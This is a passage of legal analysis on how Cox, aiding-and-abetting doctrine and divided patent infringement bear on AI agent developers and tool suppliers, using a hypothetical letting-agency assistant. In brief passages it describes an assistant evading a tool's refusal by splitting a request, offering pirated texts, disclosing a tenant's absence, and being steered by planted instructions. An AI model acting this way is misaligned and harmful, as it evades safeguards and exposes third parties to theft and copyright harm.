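Less than four weeks after *Cox*, the publishers dropped both claims in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026), which means they cannot bring them again. The notice gives no reason. *Cox* readily explains why they dropped the contributory infringement claim, but not the vicarious one, because the Supreme Court had not ruled on vicarious liability and Lee had already accepted the theory of financial benefit. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related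 Actions* (2026), Lee told the parties to withdraw the claims by amending the complaint. Her October ruling addressed only what the publishers had adequately alleged, and no court went on to test those allegations.

In a second suit, over Anthropic's alleged downloading of works through BitTorrent, the publishers moved their contributory claim from the company to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, suggests that they did so to focus on what the two men intended. Intent is easier to investigate in a person who has testified than in a company whose software answers millions of requests.

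### How courts and companies have used Cox since

The first court to distinguish *Cox* did so six days after that decision, in *Grecco v. Twitter*. Michael Grecco, a photographer, alleged that Twitter had ignored takedown notices about 111 of his photographs. A federal judge in California let his direct, contributory and vicarious claims go forward, except for 38 photographs on which he had sued too late. In a footnote, the judge distinguished *Cox* because Grecco's notices had identified the photographs, Twitter had taken no action, and Grecco had alleged that the infringement was wilful.

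The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the case as a sign that *Cox* does not protect a platform that ignores specific notices. Eric Goldman is much more skeptical in his blog post *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony* (2026). He points out that Cox had received a great many notices too, and suspects the judge had written the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled and did not want to rewrite it.

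The footnote is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion. Cox sent warnings and Twitter did not, but failing to warn users is not the same as encouraging them to infringe. The judge in *Grecco* found that failing to remove photographs did not show an aim of promoting infringement, yet she upheld the contributory claim under the test that *Cox* had rejected. Her ruling on direct infringement may matter more, because *Cox* is not a defense to a claim of direct liability. She treated Twitter's decision to leave the photographs up as its own act of displaying them. Goldman doubts that this reasoning fits the Ninth Circuit's earlier cases.

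In another early ruling, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, a judge allowed a claim over scripts that allegedly served only to fetch and prepare a dataset containing pirated books.

Several claimants have dropped their claims against AI companies before a judge had to decide them, which has helped the companies more than judges' rulings have. The claim that OpenAI contributed to its users' infringement of newspaper articles survived an early motion, when Judge Sidney Stein pointed to the newspapers' many examples of allegedly infringing output, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). OpenAI later asked for judgment on that claim, and the New York Times did not defend it after *Cox*, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports. In August 2026 Stein dismissed the newspapers'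 material contribution claims with prejudice. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for the late change. His orders, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), don't decide how *Cox* applies to an AI model. Music publishers also ended their contributory suit against X (formerly Twitter) in July.

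Other claimants are still litigating. Nanonoble, a Singapore AI company, asked a court in April to dismiss Disney's contributory claim (Robertson, *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*, 2026). Midjourney, which makes an image generator, filed a similar motion in July against Disney and Warner Bros. It argues that neither studio alleges the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios answered in August that *Cox* leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). *Cox* does leave that room, so the dispute is over whether Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement. Midjourney's motion appears to be undecided. In late September the parties were still arranging how Midjourney would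 hand over its training data (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026).

In *The Cox Shock*, Rub (2026) predicts that courts will limit the *Cox* decision. They could confine it to passive providers that lack specific knowledge and take some steps against infringement, or treat Sotomayor's opinion as the law. He thinks they are more likely to expand the related doctrines of direct liability, vicarious liability and inducement. As evidence, he notes that lower courts have worked around several Supreme Court copyright decisions that commentators expected to be revolutionary, and that the Court takes up secondary copyright liability only about once every 21 years.

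### Does it matter that an agent platform can see and steer?

It seems odd for one rule to cover both internet providers and agent developers. A provider carries data without knowing much about it, while an agent developer may plan each step of a task on its own servers, choose the tools and keep a record of the result.

Read literally, though, *Cox* does cover both. A log that shows an agent copying a novel for a named customer is better evidence of the developer's knowledge than 163,148 notices about internet connections, but knowledge is not enough for liability. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter accordingly expects the decision to help AI developers whose tools have substantial lawful uses.

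The difference would matter a great deal under Sotomayor's approach. In her view, Cox escaped liability because it could not tell who was infringing, and an agent developer often can. Only two justices took that approach, but a lower court that wanted to hold an agent platform liable could also draw on facts in Thomas's majority opinion. Thomas noted that internet providers have limited knowledge of how customers use the service and cannot directly control that use. His introduction also describes the case as being about serving the general public while knowing that "some" will infringe. A judge could decide that a developer running a customised agent for a single business is in a different position. But Thomas did not make any of these facts a condition of the rule when he stated it.

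Steering could amount to inducement, because an agent can propose the infringing step itself. For example, a user might ask for background reading and the agent might offer to fetch a pirated textbook. If the developer had instructed the agent to obtain full texts by any available means, or advertised it as a way to avoid paying for books, the case would resemble *Kalem*. If the model generated the offer without any such instruction, the offer would be weak evidence of what the developer intended. If the developer then learned of such offers and did nothing, the claimant could show only knowledge and inaction, as in *Cox*. The developer's instructions to its agent could therefore become more important evidence than the agent's logs.

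The maker of a general agent will rarely be liable on the ground that the tool is tailored to infringement, because the agent can book flights and answer email as well as copy books. Liability on this ground is more likely for the maker of a narrow tool, and judging by the scripts in *Nazemian*, a court may examine one component separately from the product around it.

Control matters most outside contributory infringement. It is one of the two parts of the test for vicarious liability, and it makes a direct infringement claim easier to argue. For direct infringement, courts usually ask whose act of will, or "volitional conduct", made the copy. In *Cablevision* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that customers who chose television programmes to record made the copies themselves, even though the recordings were stored on the cable company's servers. When an agent selects the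 text, the user may not know that anything is being copied, and the argument that the user made the copy is much weaker.

Knowledge also still matters in trademark law. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing a trademark. An agent developer that kept serving a known seller of counterfeit handbags could be liable, even though comparable facts would not make it liable under copyright law. Ochoa sees little reason for the two bodies of law to differ and expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge *Inwood*.

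### The letting agency copies a guidebook

Suppose the letting agency gives its assistant two more tools. One opens an online city guide, to which the agency has a single-reader subscription, and the other turns text into a booklet. An employee asks for a welcome pack for new tenants. The assistant opens the guide, copies a 20-page chapter into a booklet and uses the message sender to deliver it to 300 tenants. Reading the chapter was lawful, and making booklets and sending emails are generally lawful too. The guide's publisher, which sells that chapter for $10, sues everyone involved.

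The publisher can establish a wrong more easily than the burgled tenant can, because direct copyright infringement does not require intention or even carelessness. The unauthorised copying is itself a wrong, even though nobody meant any harm. The agency is the obvious defendant, since the copying was its act for the same reasons as the message in version B. It would be a poor defence for the agency to say that it never asked for the guide to be copied.

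The agent developer has a good answer to the contributory claim because it sold an assistant for managing rented homes, which has many lawful uses, and did not encourage anyone to copy guidebooks. That answer should hold even if the publisher had sent the developer 50 notices about earlier welcome packs, though a judge who followed *Grecco* might let the claim past the first stage. It should also hold if the member of staff had deliberately told the assistant to copy the chapter, because that would make him more culpable but would not show that the developer intended the copying.

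On the vicarious claim, the developer can probably stop the assistant in the middle of a task, which is more control than Cox had. The financial benefit is harder to prove. If the agency pays a flat monthly fee, the Fourth Circuit's reasoning protects the developer. If it pays for each task, the publisher can cite *Concord* to argue that the developer earned money from this copying. But in *Concord* the judge could infer that people chose Claude partly to get lyrics, whereas a letting agency buys an assistant to arrange repairs and viewings, so the $3,000 of free chapters probably had nothing to do with the sale.

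The developer could also be sued for making the copies itself. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, the copying physically happened there, and no person chose the chapter. A court could still follow *Cablevision* and attribute the copies to the customer who started the task. Or it could decide that responsibility depends on who chose what to copy, and attribute the copies to the developer because its system chose the chapter. *Cox* has no bearing on that question, and a developer found to have made the copies is liable regardless of its intent.

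The model developer is in a similar but safer position. It may earn a fee for every page its model processes, but it ordinarily has less control over the assistant's work and did not connect the tools. The suppliers of the booklet maker and the message sender are safer still. The booklet maker resembles Sony's video recorder, and the message sender is about as close to Cox's internet service as an agent's tool can get, since it carries whatever text it receives. Neither supplier would become contributorily liable merely by learning what the letting agency had sent.

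## When does supplying a tool amount to aiding and abetting?

The burgled tenant has no copyright to enforce, so *Cox* does not decide his claim. He would have to rely on general tort law, whose rule for people who help a wrongdoer is broader than *Cox* in one respect. A helper can be liable without encouraging anyone or supplying something made for the wrong, but the helper must know about the wrong. Courts have struggled for decades with how much a seller must know and whether knowledge alone can ever be enough.

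Many US courts start from section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979). Under that section, a person is liable for another's tort if he knows that the other is breaching a duty and gives him "substantial assistance or encouragement". A comment to the section lists five factors for courts to weigh: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, his relation to the wrongdoer and his state of mind. Under the comment, the help must also have been a substantial factor in causing the tort, as the Vermont court noted in *Concord General Mutual Insurance Company v. Gritman*.

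### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In December 1980, Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam while burgling his home in Washington. Halberstam's estate sued Welch and Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. She was not at the house, and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing.

Welch had no job, but the couple became rich. He went out most evenings and came back with antiques, jewellery and precious metals, some of which he melted into ingots in a furnace in the garage. Hamilton kept the books. Buyers made their cheques out to her, she falsified her tax returns as Welch told her to, and she recorded the money coming in but no payments to suppliers.

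The federal appeals court in Washington, in an opinion by Judge Wald, set out three elements of aiding and abetting:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. When giving the help, the defendant was generally aware of having a role in something illegal or tortious.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the main wrong.

To decide whether help was substantial, the court used the five considerations from the *Restatement* and added a sixth, how long the help lasted. It held Hamilton liable because she had for years turned stolen goods into usable money, which every thief needs. Knowing that Welch was committing some kind of property crime was enough, because violence is a foreseeable risk of such crimes.

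*Halberstam* shows that an ordinary, lawful service such as bookkeeping can amount to aiding and abetting. But Hamilton had one client, lived with him and saw the furnace, so her position was very different from that of a software company with a million customers.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), courts weigh a defendant's knowledge and help together, so a weaker showing of one requires a stronger showing of the other. If the help was slight or routine, the victim needs more evidence that the defendant knew of the wrong and meant to assist it, while a court may more readily infer conscious participation from direct and extraordinary help. Watching an assault in silence usually isn't substantial assistance, but shouting "Kill him!" can be, even though it is only two words, because there is little doubt about what the speaker wants.

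The scale has a lower limit, since a defendant who knows nothing of any wrong has not consciously taken part in one, however useful the help was. A defendant who knows of a wrong can be liable without knowing every detail. For example, someone who helps others break into a building at night can be liable for the fire if the intruders light torches to see and accidentally burn the building down.

### Sugar and morphine

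Courts still use two criminal cases from the 1940s to decide when a seller has joined a customer's crime. Both concerned conspiracy, which differs from aiding and abetting because it requires an agreement.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors charged people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Judge Learned Hand, in the federal appeals court in New York, thought a seller did not become a conspirator merely by knowing what the buyer would do with the goods. The seller had to promote the venture and have a stake in its outcome. Hand had taken a similar view of accomplices two years earlier in *United States v. Peoni*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2473 Case Law* summarizes *Peoni* as requiring an accomplice to take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and try to make it succeed. The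 Supreme Court upheld the result in *Falcone* on the narrower ground that, even if the sellers knew their customers were distilling illegally, the evidence did not show they knew of a conspiracy.

*Direct Sales v. United States* (1943) reached the opposite result. Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy, supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much by weight. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Supreme Court's later account of the case appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith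 & Wesson* (2025).

Direct Sales must have known what Tate was doing, because no small-town practice could use so much morphine. It also used discounts and sales pressure to get him to buy more, which made sense only if he went on breaking the law, so Direct Sales had a commercial interest in his crime. Unlike sugar, morphine was legally restricted because of the harm it could do, and a seller of restricted goods has more reason to notice an odd order.

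Most AI tools are closer to sugar than to morphine. But in *Direct Sales*, a court could infer that the seller wanted Tate to succeed from his orders and how the seller responded to them, even if no one there had said so. A company that charges by use has very detailed records of its customers' orders.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US statute that lets victims of terrorism recover triple damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack. The statute names *Halberstam* as the framework for such claims.

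The family alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that recommendation algorithms had shown ISIS videos to people likely to be interested, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of the content. The family also alleged that Google had approved some ISIS videos for advertising and shared the revenue with ISIS.

All nine justices ruled for the companies. They accepted that the complaint satisfied the first two elements of *Halberstam*, since ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they played some role in its activities. The claim failed on the third element. The companies had built platforms that anyone could use, and their relationship with ISIS was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", as it was with other users. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that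 the gunman had an account.

The recommendation algorithms did not make the companies liable for aiding and abetting. The family described them as matching any content with any user likely to view it, and the justices regarded them as part of the infrastructure. After setting them up, the companies had at most "stood back and watched", and tort law rarely holds people liable for aiding and abetting when they only fail to stop a wrong. The claim about shared revenue failed because the complaint gave no amounts, leaving open the possibility that Google had approved only one video and paid only $50.

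The justices also worried about how far the theory would go. Because nothing connected the platforms to this attack in particular, the theory would have made them liable for every ISIS attack in the world. It would also make a phone company liable for drug deals that its customers arranged by phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court suggested what might have been enough. A company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable, and the justices cited *Direct Sales* on this point. A platform that "consciously and selectively" promoted a particular group's content might also be liable. In those cases the help would be more direct, and the victims might need less evidence of the company's state of mind. A legal duty to remove the content would also have helped the family's case, although the justices doubted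 it would have been sufficient.

Justice Jackson added that the decision depended on what these complaints alleged about these algorithms, and that general principles from one statute do not necessarily apply in other areas of law. The tenant would be suing under state law, where *Taamneh* is persuasive but state courts do not have to follow it.

### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

Two years later the justices applied the same principles to a physical product. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most claims over criminal misuse, with an exception for those that knowingly break gun sales laws. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns unlawfully to traffickers.

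Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, had "little doubt" that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any sale that a manufacturer had assisted, or named the dealers who were supposedly the main wrongdoers. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, which then sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think a manufacturer knew which dealers were breaking the law. By Mexico's own account, the manufacturers sold to everyone on equal terms.

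Mexico also complained that the manufacturers made military-style rifles and guns with Spanish-language names, both popular with cartels, and had not developed serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Kagan answered that many law-abiding people also bought these guns, and that failing to improve a design did not amount to taking part in a crime.

Mexico might have had a stronger case with evidence that a manufacturer knew of particular unlawful sales and did something to promote them. Without evidence of specific sales, it had to show that the manufacturers' help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Kagan's reasoning was partly about the statute, because a broad reading of its exception would have allowed the lawsuits Congress meant to stop. But she also made a general point that a merchant who knows some customers will misuse his goods is not liable for their crimes unless he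 takes steps to promote them, as The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts show.

### When near-certain knowledge counts as intent

Both decisions require the defendant to have wanted the wrong to succeed. Read strictly, this requirement would excuse a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who has just said whom he will shoot, as long as the shopkeeper only wants the money.

In her separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox* decision, Justice Sotomayor relied on an older principle from the *Restatement*, under which a person who acts knowing that a consequence is certain, or substantially certain, is treated as having wanted it. She reasoned that someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody could be liable for aiding the shooting, even if he would have preferred that nobody be shot.

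But the knowledge must be specific, so notices that identified only an internet connection were not enough to hold Cox liable. Sotomayor compared Cox's sales to smaller internet providers with the gun makers' sales to distributors because in both cases an independent business stood between the supplier and the wrongdoer.

Sotomayor's view is hard to square with a passage in *Smith & Wesson*, an opinion she had joined. Kagan wrote there that it was "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers, without more, could ever count as aiding and abetting. The two may be consistent, because a known rogue dealer also makes lawful sales, so a manufacturer that supplies him can't be certain that any particular gun will go to a trafficker. A supplier has no such doubt about the man who has announced his plan. If that is right, a supplier's liability depends less on how bad its customer is than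 on whether it knows what the customer will do with the particular purchase. Sotomayor's opinion shows how a court could reason but does not bind any court.

### Google and the chatbot companion

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved an aiding-and-abetting claim against a company that supplied an AI developer. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Character's founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google later supplied it with computing services.

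In May 2025 a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss two claims against Google, one for making a component of a defective product and the other for aiding and abetting. In the Bloomberg Government commentary *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe explains that Google had provided cloud infrastructure, including specialised processors, that was essential to running Character.AI. Kempe describes this as substantial assistance that went beyond generic business services. The plaintiff, Garcia, alleged that Google knew the dangers of such chatbots from its own earlier research.

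Renting out computers is about as routine as providing phone lines, but the wrong that Google allegedly assisted was different from the one in *Taamneh*. The families in *Taamneh* had to connect the platforms with a killing by someone the companies did not know. Garcia said that the main wrongdoer was Character Technologies, which had released a dangerous product to the public, and Google knew Character Technologies very well. On that theory, Google could be liable without having heard of her son.

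The argument still has a gap, because someone can know that chatbots of this kind can be dangerous without knowing that a particular company is breaching its duty by releasing one. A jury might have found that Google knew only about the danger. The ruling came at the motion-to-dismiss stage, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no court decided whether Google had known or helped enough to be liable.

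Suits filed in 2026 also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting. When the alleged wrongdoer is a chatbot user, the claimant has some advantages that Alassaf's family lacked, because a chatbot replies to one person about that person's plans and the developer may have a record of the conversation. But the developer can argue that it offers everyone the same service and that it doesn't know what is in a conversation none of its employees has read. The claim is much stronger if employees reviewed the account, understood what the user intended and kept serving him. If they closed the account but warned no one, the complaint is again about inaction, and the claimant would do better to argue that the company had a duty to warn.

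### Can a toolmaker be a criminal?

Criminal law applies a similar test with more at stake. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for lawyers, compares two prosecutions of companies whose services criminals used.

Backpage ran a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. Its staff edited advertisements to remove explicit offers of sex for money and coached advertisers on how to evade its own moderators. Backpage also pursued the market its competitor Craigslist had abandoned. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. FedEx carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies and, according to prosecutors, continued after repeated warnings from the authorities. But it treated those pharmacies like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. The judge had asked to hear from two federal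 drug agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

Just Security draws three questions from the contrast: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. For AI companies, Just Security expects prosecutors to look for deliberate choices, such as configuring a model to bypass its safety filters. It considers general awareness of misuse unlikely to be enough, even after warnings.

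The prosecution of Roman Storm is a harder test because his product was mostly software that ran by itself. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency. Users pay coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides where the money came from. This keeps users' finances private, but it is also very useful to thieves. After 2020, the makers could no longer change the core software, which runs on a public blockchain, but they still had a website through which many people used it.

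Federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They said criminals had laundered more than $1 billion through Tornado Cash, and that Storm knew this and continued to profit. His defence was that he had built a privacy tool and did not control who used it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, which left prosecutors free to seek a second trial on those charges.

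The verdict is a weaker precedent for toolmakers than either side's supporters might like. The jury convicted Storm on a charge that, by the time of the trial, concerned transmitting money known to come from crime. It did not require jurors to find that he wanted the thieves to succeed. The jury could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges, which came closer to that question.

In the same month, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets but called the law "technology neutral". His remarks describe how one administration intended to use its discretion. They don't bind courts or protect anyone against a civil claim like the tenant's.

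### Does an agent that plans the steps give more than neutral help?

In version A of the letting-agency case, a staff member uses the assistant to send the burglar the address and the dates. He is plainly an aider and abettor, because he knows about the burglary and supplies what the burglar needs. *Halberstam* suggests that if the tenant had come home early and been hurt, the staff member could be liable for the injury too.

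The tenant's case is far stronger than the Alassaf family's on how much help each company gave. The agent developer's product found the dates, looked up the address, put them together and sent them, which is how the burglar found an empty home. ISIS's use of Twitter, by contrast, had no known connection with the Istanbul attack.

A plaintiff could also argue that an agent is not neutral in the way a recommendation algorithm is. The algorithms in *Taamneh* sorted whatever content there was, while an agent works out how to achieve a particular user's aim, choosing tools and writing messages for each request. The justices left open the possibility of liability for companies that provide a service in an unusual way, and the plaintiff could say that tailoring a plan to a burglar's request fits that description better than recommending a video does.

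But the developer made its choices before the request arrived. It built an assistant that plans whatever users ask for, within limits that apply to all of them, and did not decide to treat this user differently. The planning shows that the help was substantial, but not that anyone at the company knew about a burglary. On the sliding scale, a claimant who proves a large amount of help needs less evidence of knowledge but still needs some. The claim therefore fails if the company genuinely did not know about the burglary.

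The developer's position would be worse if it had chosen the troubling behaviour. For example, the address lookup might reject requests that mention absent occupants, and the assistant might get the same result by splitting the request into two innocent ones. This resembles Backpage's staff coaching advertisers past the moderators, but only superficially if the model found the workaround by itself. If the developer had told the assistant to find ways around refusals, a person would have made that decision, but the tenant would still have to show that the person knew such workarounds were helping wrongdoers.

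### Can the software's "knowledge" be its maker's?

The assistant may have processed a message in which the staff member explained exactly why he wanted the dates. If that counted as the developer's knowledge, the tenant would have nearly everything he needs to prove aiding and abetting.

The law ordinarily attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. That rule depends on agency, and under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* a program is an instrument, not an agent. A log entry that no employee has seen is therefore more like an unopened letter than something an employee was told.

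*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts examine three observable features of an AI system: the goals it pursues, what it predicts, and its safety architecture. Courts would use these as proxies for intent, foresight and the standard of care, without treating the software as a mind. The features would then be evidence about the people who designed, adapted, deployed or used the system. In the paper's example, an agent asked for a harmless market report launches other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Although no human ordered the copying, the system's design may be evidence of what people chose to permit.

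This approach is promising for claims of carelessness but less useful for aiding and abetting. Evidence that a company designed its product badly, or should have foreseen misuse, doesn't show that it knew of a wrong and joined in. A design could show a shared aim in an extreme case, such as an agent built to search for empty homes and rank them by the value of their contents, but the letting agency's assistant is nothing like that.

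Monitoring can make a developer aware of a conversation that otherwise only its software would have processed. If an automated filter flags the conversation and an employee reads the alert, the developer knows. If nobody checks the alerts, the tenant can argue that the company deliberately avoided finding out, which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge. The tenant would need evidence that someone suspected the truth and chose not to look, and a backlog would not usually be enough. The judge in *Concord v. Anthropic* was willing to infer at an early stage that a company had learned about specific users from its guardrails, so a complaint on similar facts could survive even if the evidence later failed to support it.

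### The other companies, and versions B and C

In version A, one of the letting agency's employees knew everything, but a company is generally not treated as knowing what an employee conceals while acting purely for his own ends or those of someone other than the company. The agency would be aiding and abetting only if a manager had found out and let him keep using the system.

The model developer and the three tool providers are more remote from the burglary. They offer the same service to everyone, have no dealings with the burglar, and each see only part of the task. Like the gun makers, the model developer has an independent business between itself and the user. The address lookup provider would risk liability only if the facts resembled those in *Direct Sales*. A letting agency might need 50 addresses a month. If one account bought 15,000, all for homes whose occupants were away, and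 the provider offered it a bulk discount after the police had called about burglaries, a jury could infer that the provider wanted the trade to continue.

Since nobody at the companies in version B knew of a burglary, the tenant would have to try the theory from *Garcia* and name a different main wrongdoer. He would argue that the agent developer breached its duty by selling an assistant that gives away private information, and that the model developer knew this and supplied the model anyway. Published tests showing that models disclose too much would help prove that the model developer knew of the general problem. He would also need evidence about this product, such as an email in which the model developer's engineers warned that the assistant was sending tenants' absence dates to contractors. Even then, he would have to show that the engineers understood not only that the product had a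 flaw, but also that selling it was a breach of duty.

In version C the companies had never heard of the stranger, though they may well have known that such people can plant instructions for agents to read. In *Smith & Wesson* the manufacturers knew that criminals removed serial numbers, but their failure to prevent it did not make them accomplices. A company is more exposed if it learns of a particular planted text and leaves it in place, especially if it keeps running the agent on that text, because running the agent is an act and not just a failure to intervene. If the companies lacked that knowledge, the tenant's complaint is that they were careless.

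## What if no single company performs the whole wrong?

Aiding and abetting requires a main wrongdoer. In version B of the letting-agency case, each company contributed only a part that was harmless in itself, so nobody connected with the assistant is clearly the main wrongdoer.

Patent law has dealt with wrongs divided in this way more fully than other fields, because a patent can cover a combination whose parts are all free to use. A method patent protects a series of steps for doing something. Suppose an inventor patented a method of reading someone's travel dates from a calendar, finding their address and sending both to a contractor. Anyone could still perform any one of these steps, and only someone who performed all three would infringe. If three companies each performed one step, the inventor might feel robbed, but each company could say that it had not infringed.

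### Akamai v. Limelight

The leading dispute was about delivering web pages. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology owned a patent on storing the bulky parts of a website, such as videos, on a network of servers near the people viewing them, and Akamai held the exclusive licence. One step of the patented method was "tagging", or marking the files the network should store. Limelight ran a competing network and performed every step of one version of the method except tagging, which it left to its customers. Akamai sued in 2006, and a jury awarded it more than $40 million.

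The law then changed in 2008, when the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, ruled in a different case that a company directly infringes a method patent only if it performs every step itself or controls whoever performs the rest. The trial judge decided that Limelight did not control its customers' tagging and threw out the verdict. In 2012 the Federal Circuit ruled that Akamai could instead argue inducement under section 271(b) of the Patent Act, because Limelight and its customers had together carried out all the steps and Limelight had encouraged the customers to do their part.

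In 2014, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected liability for inducing patent infringement when no one is responsible for the full set of patented steps. A patent gives its owner rights only in the full set, so without someone responsible for all the steps, there is no infringement to induce. Justice Samuel Alito argued that if inducement did not require infringement, courts would have no principled way to excuse a defendant who pays someone to perform one step of a 12-step process when nobody performs the other 11. He also noted that Congress knew how to write a broader rule, because section 271(f) covers companies that ship a patented machine's parts abroad for assembly, even though assembling them there does not infringe.

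Alito acknowledged the objection that a company could avoid liability for patent infringement by leaving one step to its customers. He blamed this problem on the Federal Circuit's narrow rule on direct infringement, which the justices had assumed was correct without deciding the question. He added that the appeals court was free to reconsider the rule.

The appeals court did so unanimously. Under the Federal Circuit's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc* (2015), one party is responsible for steps that another performs in two situations:

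- It directs or controls the other's performance. It may do this through an agent or a contract. It may also do it by making a benefit, or participation in an activity, conditional on the step and establishing how or when the other performs it.
- The two form a joint enterprise, which requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose and an equal right to direct the work.

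Limelight met the test for control. Its standard contract made customers responsible for tagging, and a welcome letter gave them a hostname to build into their web pages. Limelight also supplied step-by-step instructions, and its engineers helped with installation and testing. Customers who skipped the steps got no service. The court reinstated the jury's verdict.

This differs from ordinary vicarious liability, as the judges recognised in a footnote, because Limelight's customers committed no wrong by tagging their own files. The tagging mattered only because the court added it to Limelight's own acts. This approach suits harmful combinations of tools well because it lets a court combine acts that are innocent separately.

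An agent platform might satisfy the same test. Suppose it lists a tool only if the tool's provider agrees to answer requests in a set format, and its agent decides when to call the tool. The platform has arguably made a benefit conditional on the provider's step and set the manner and timing of that step. The platform would reply that a provider can list a tool that the agent never calls, whereas nobody could use Limelight's service without tagging.

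### Who puts a system into service?

A patent can also cover a system of connected parts, and a court may then have to decide who used the system. In the Federal Circuit's *Centillion Data v. Qwest Comm* (2011), the patent covered a system for delivering telephone billing data. The system combined a phone company's computers with a customer's computer, which analysed the data. Qwest, a phone company, ran its own computers and offered customers software for theirs.

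The court held that using a system means putting the whole system into service, by controlling it and benefiting from it. Qwest's customers did this without touching Qwest's computers, either by sending a query or by subscribing once, after which Qwest's computers produced a report every month. Qwest did not use the system because it never put the customer's computer into service. It did not make the system either, because the customer completed it by supplying the computer and installing the software. Centillion, the patent's owner, called Qwest the "mastermind", but customers were free not to install the software. The court did not decide whether any customer had infringed or whether Qwest had induced infringement.

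The Federal Circuit's *CloudofChange, LLC v. NCR Corporation* (2024) applied the same rule to a cloud service that shops used to design the screens on their tills. The court reversed a $13.2 million jury award against NCR, the service's supplier, because the shops, not NCR, put the system into service. NCR's contract required the shops to arrange their own internet connection, but the court held that requiring one component did not amount to controlling their use of the whole system. The relevant benefit was the finished till screens, not NCR's subscription income. CloudofChange had dropped its other theories, including inducement, so the ruling doesn't show that NCR would have defeated those too.

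On this reasoning, the letting agency is the user of its assistant. One instruction from its staff starts the whole process, much as one subscription started Qwest's monthly reports, and the agency receives the quotes. *Akamai* points more towards the platform, because the platform sets the terms on which others take part.

The comparison with Qwest's customers has a weakness, though. Those customers received the billing reports they asked for. The agency asked for quotes, but the assistant also disclosed a tenant's absence, which nobody had requested and which didn't benefit the agency. A court might accept that the agency used the assistant but hesitate to find that the agency put that particular combination into service.

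### Which part needs a lawful use?

A company that neither performs nor controls the whole wrong may still be liable for supplying a part of it. Section 271(c) of the Patent Act applies to someone who sells a component that forms a material part of a patented invention, knowing it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. Ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses are exempt. As with inducement, the seller is liable only if someone infringes directly.

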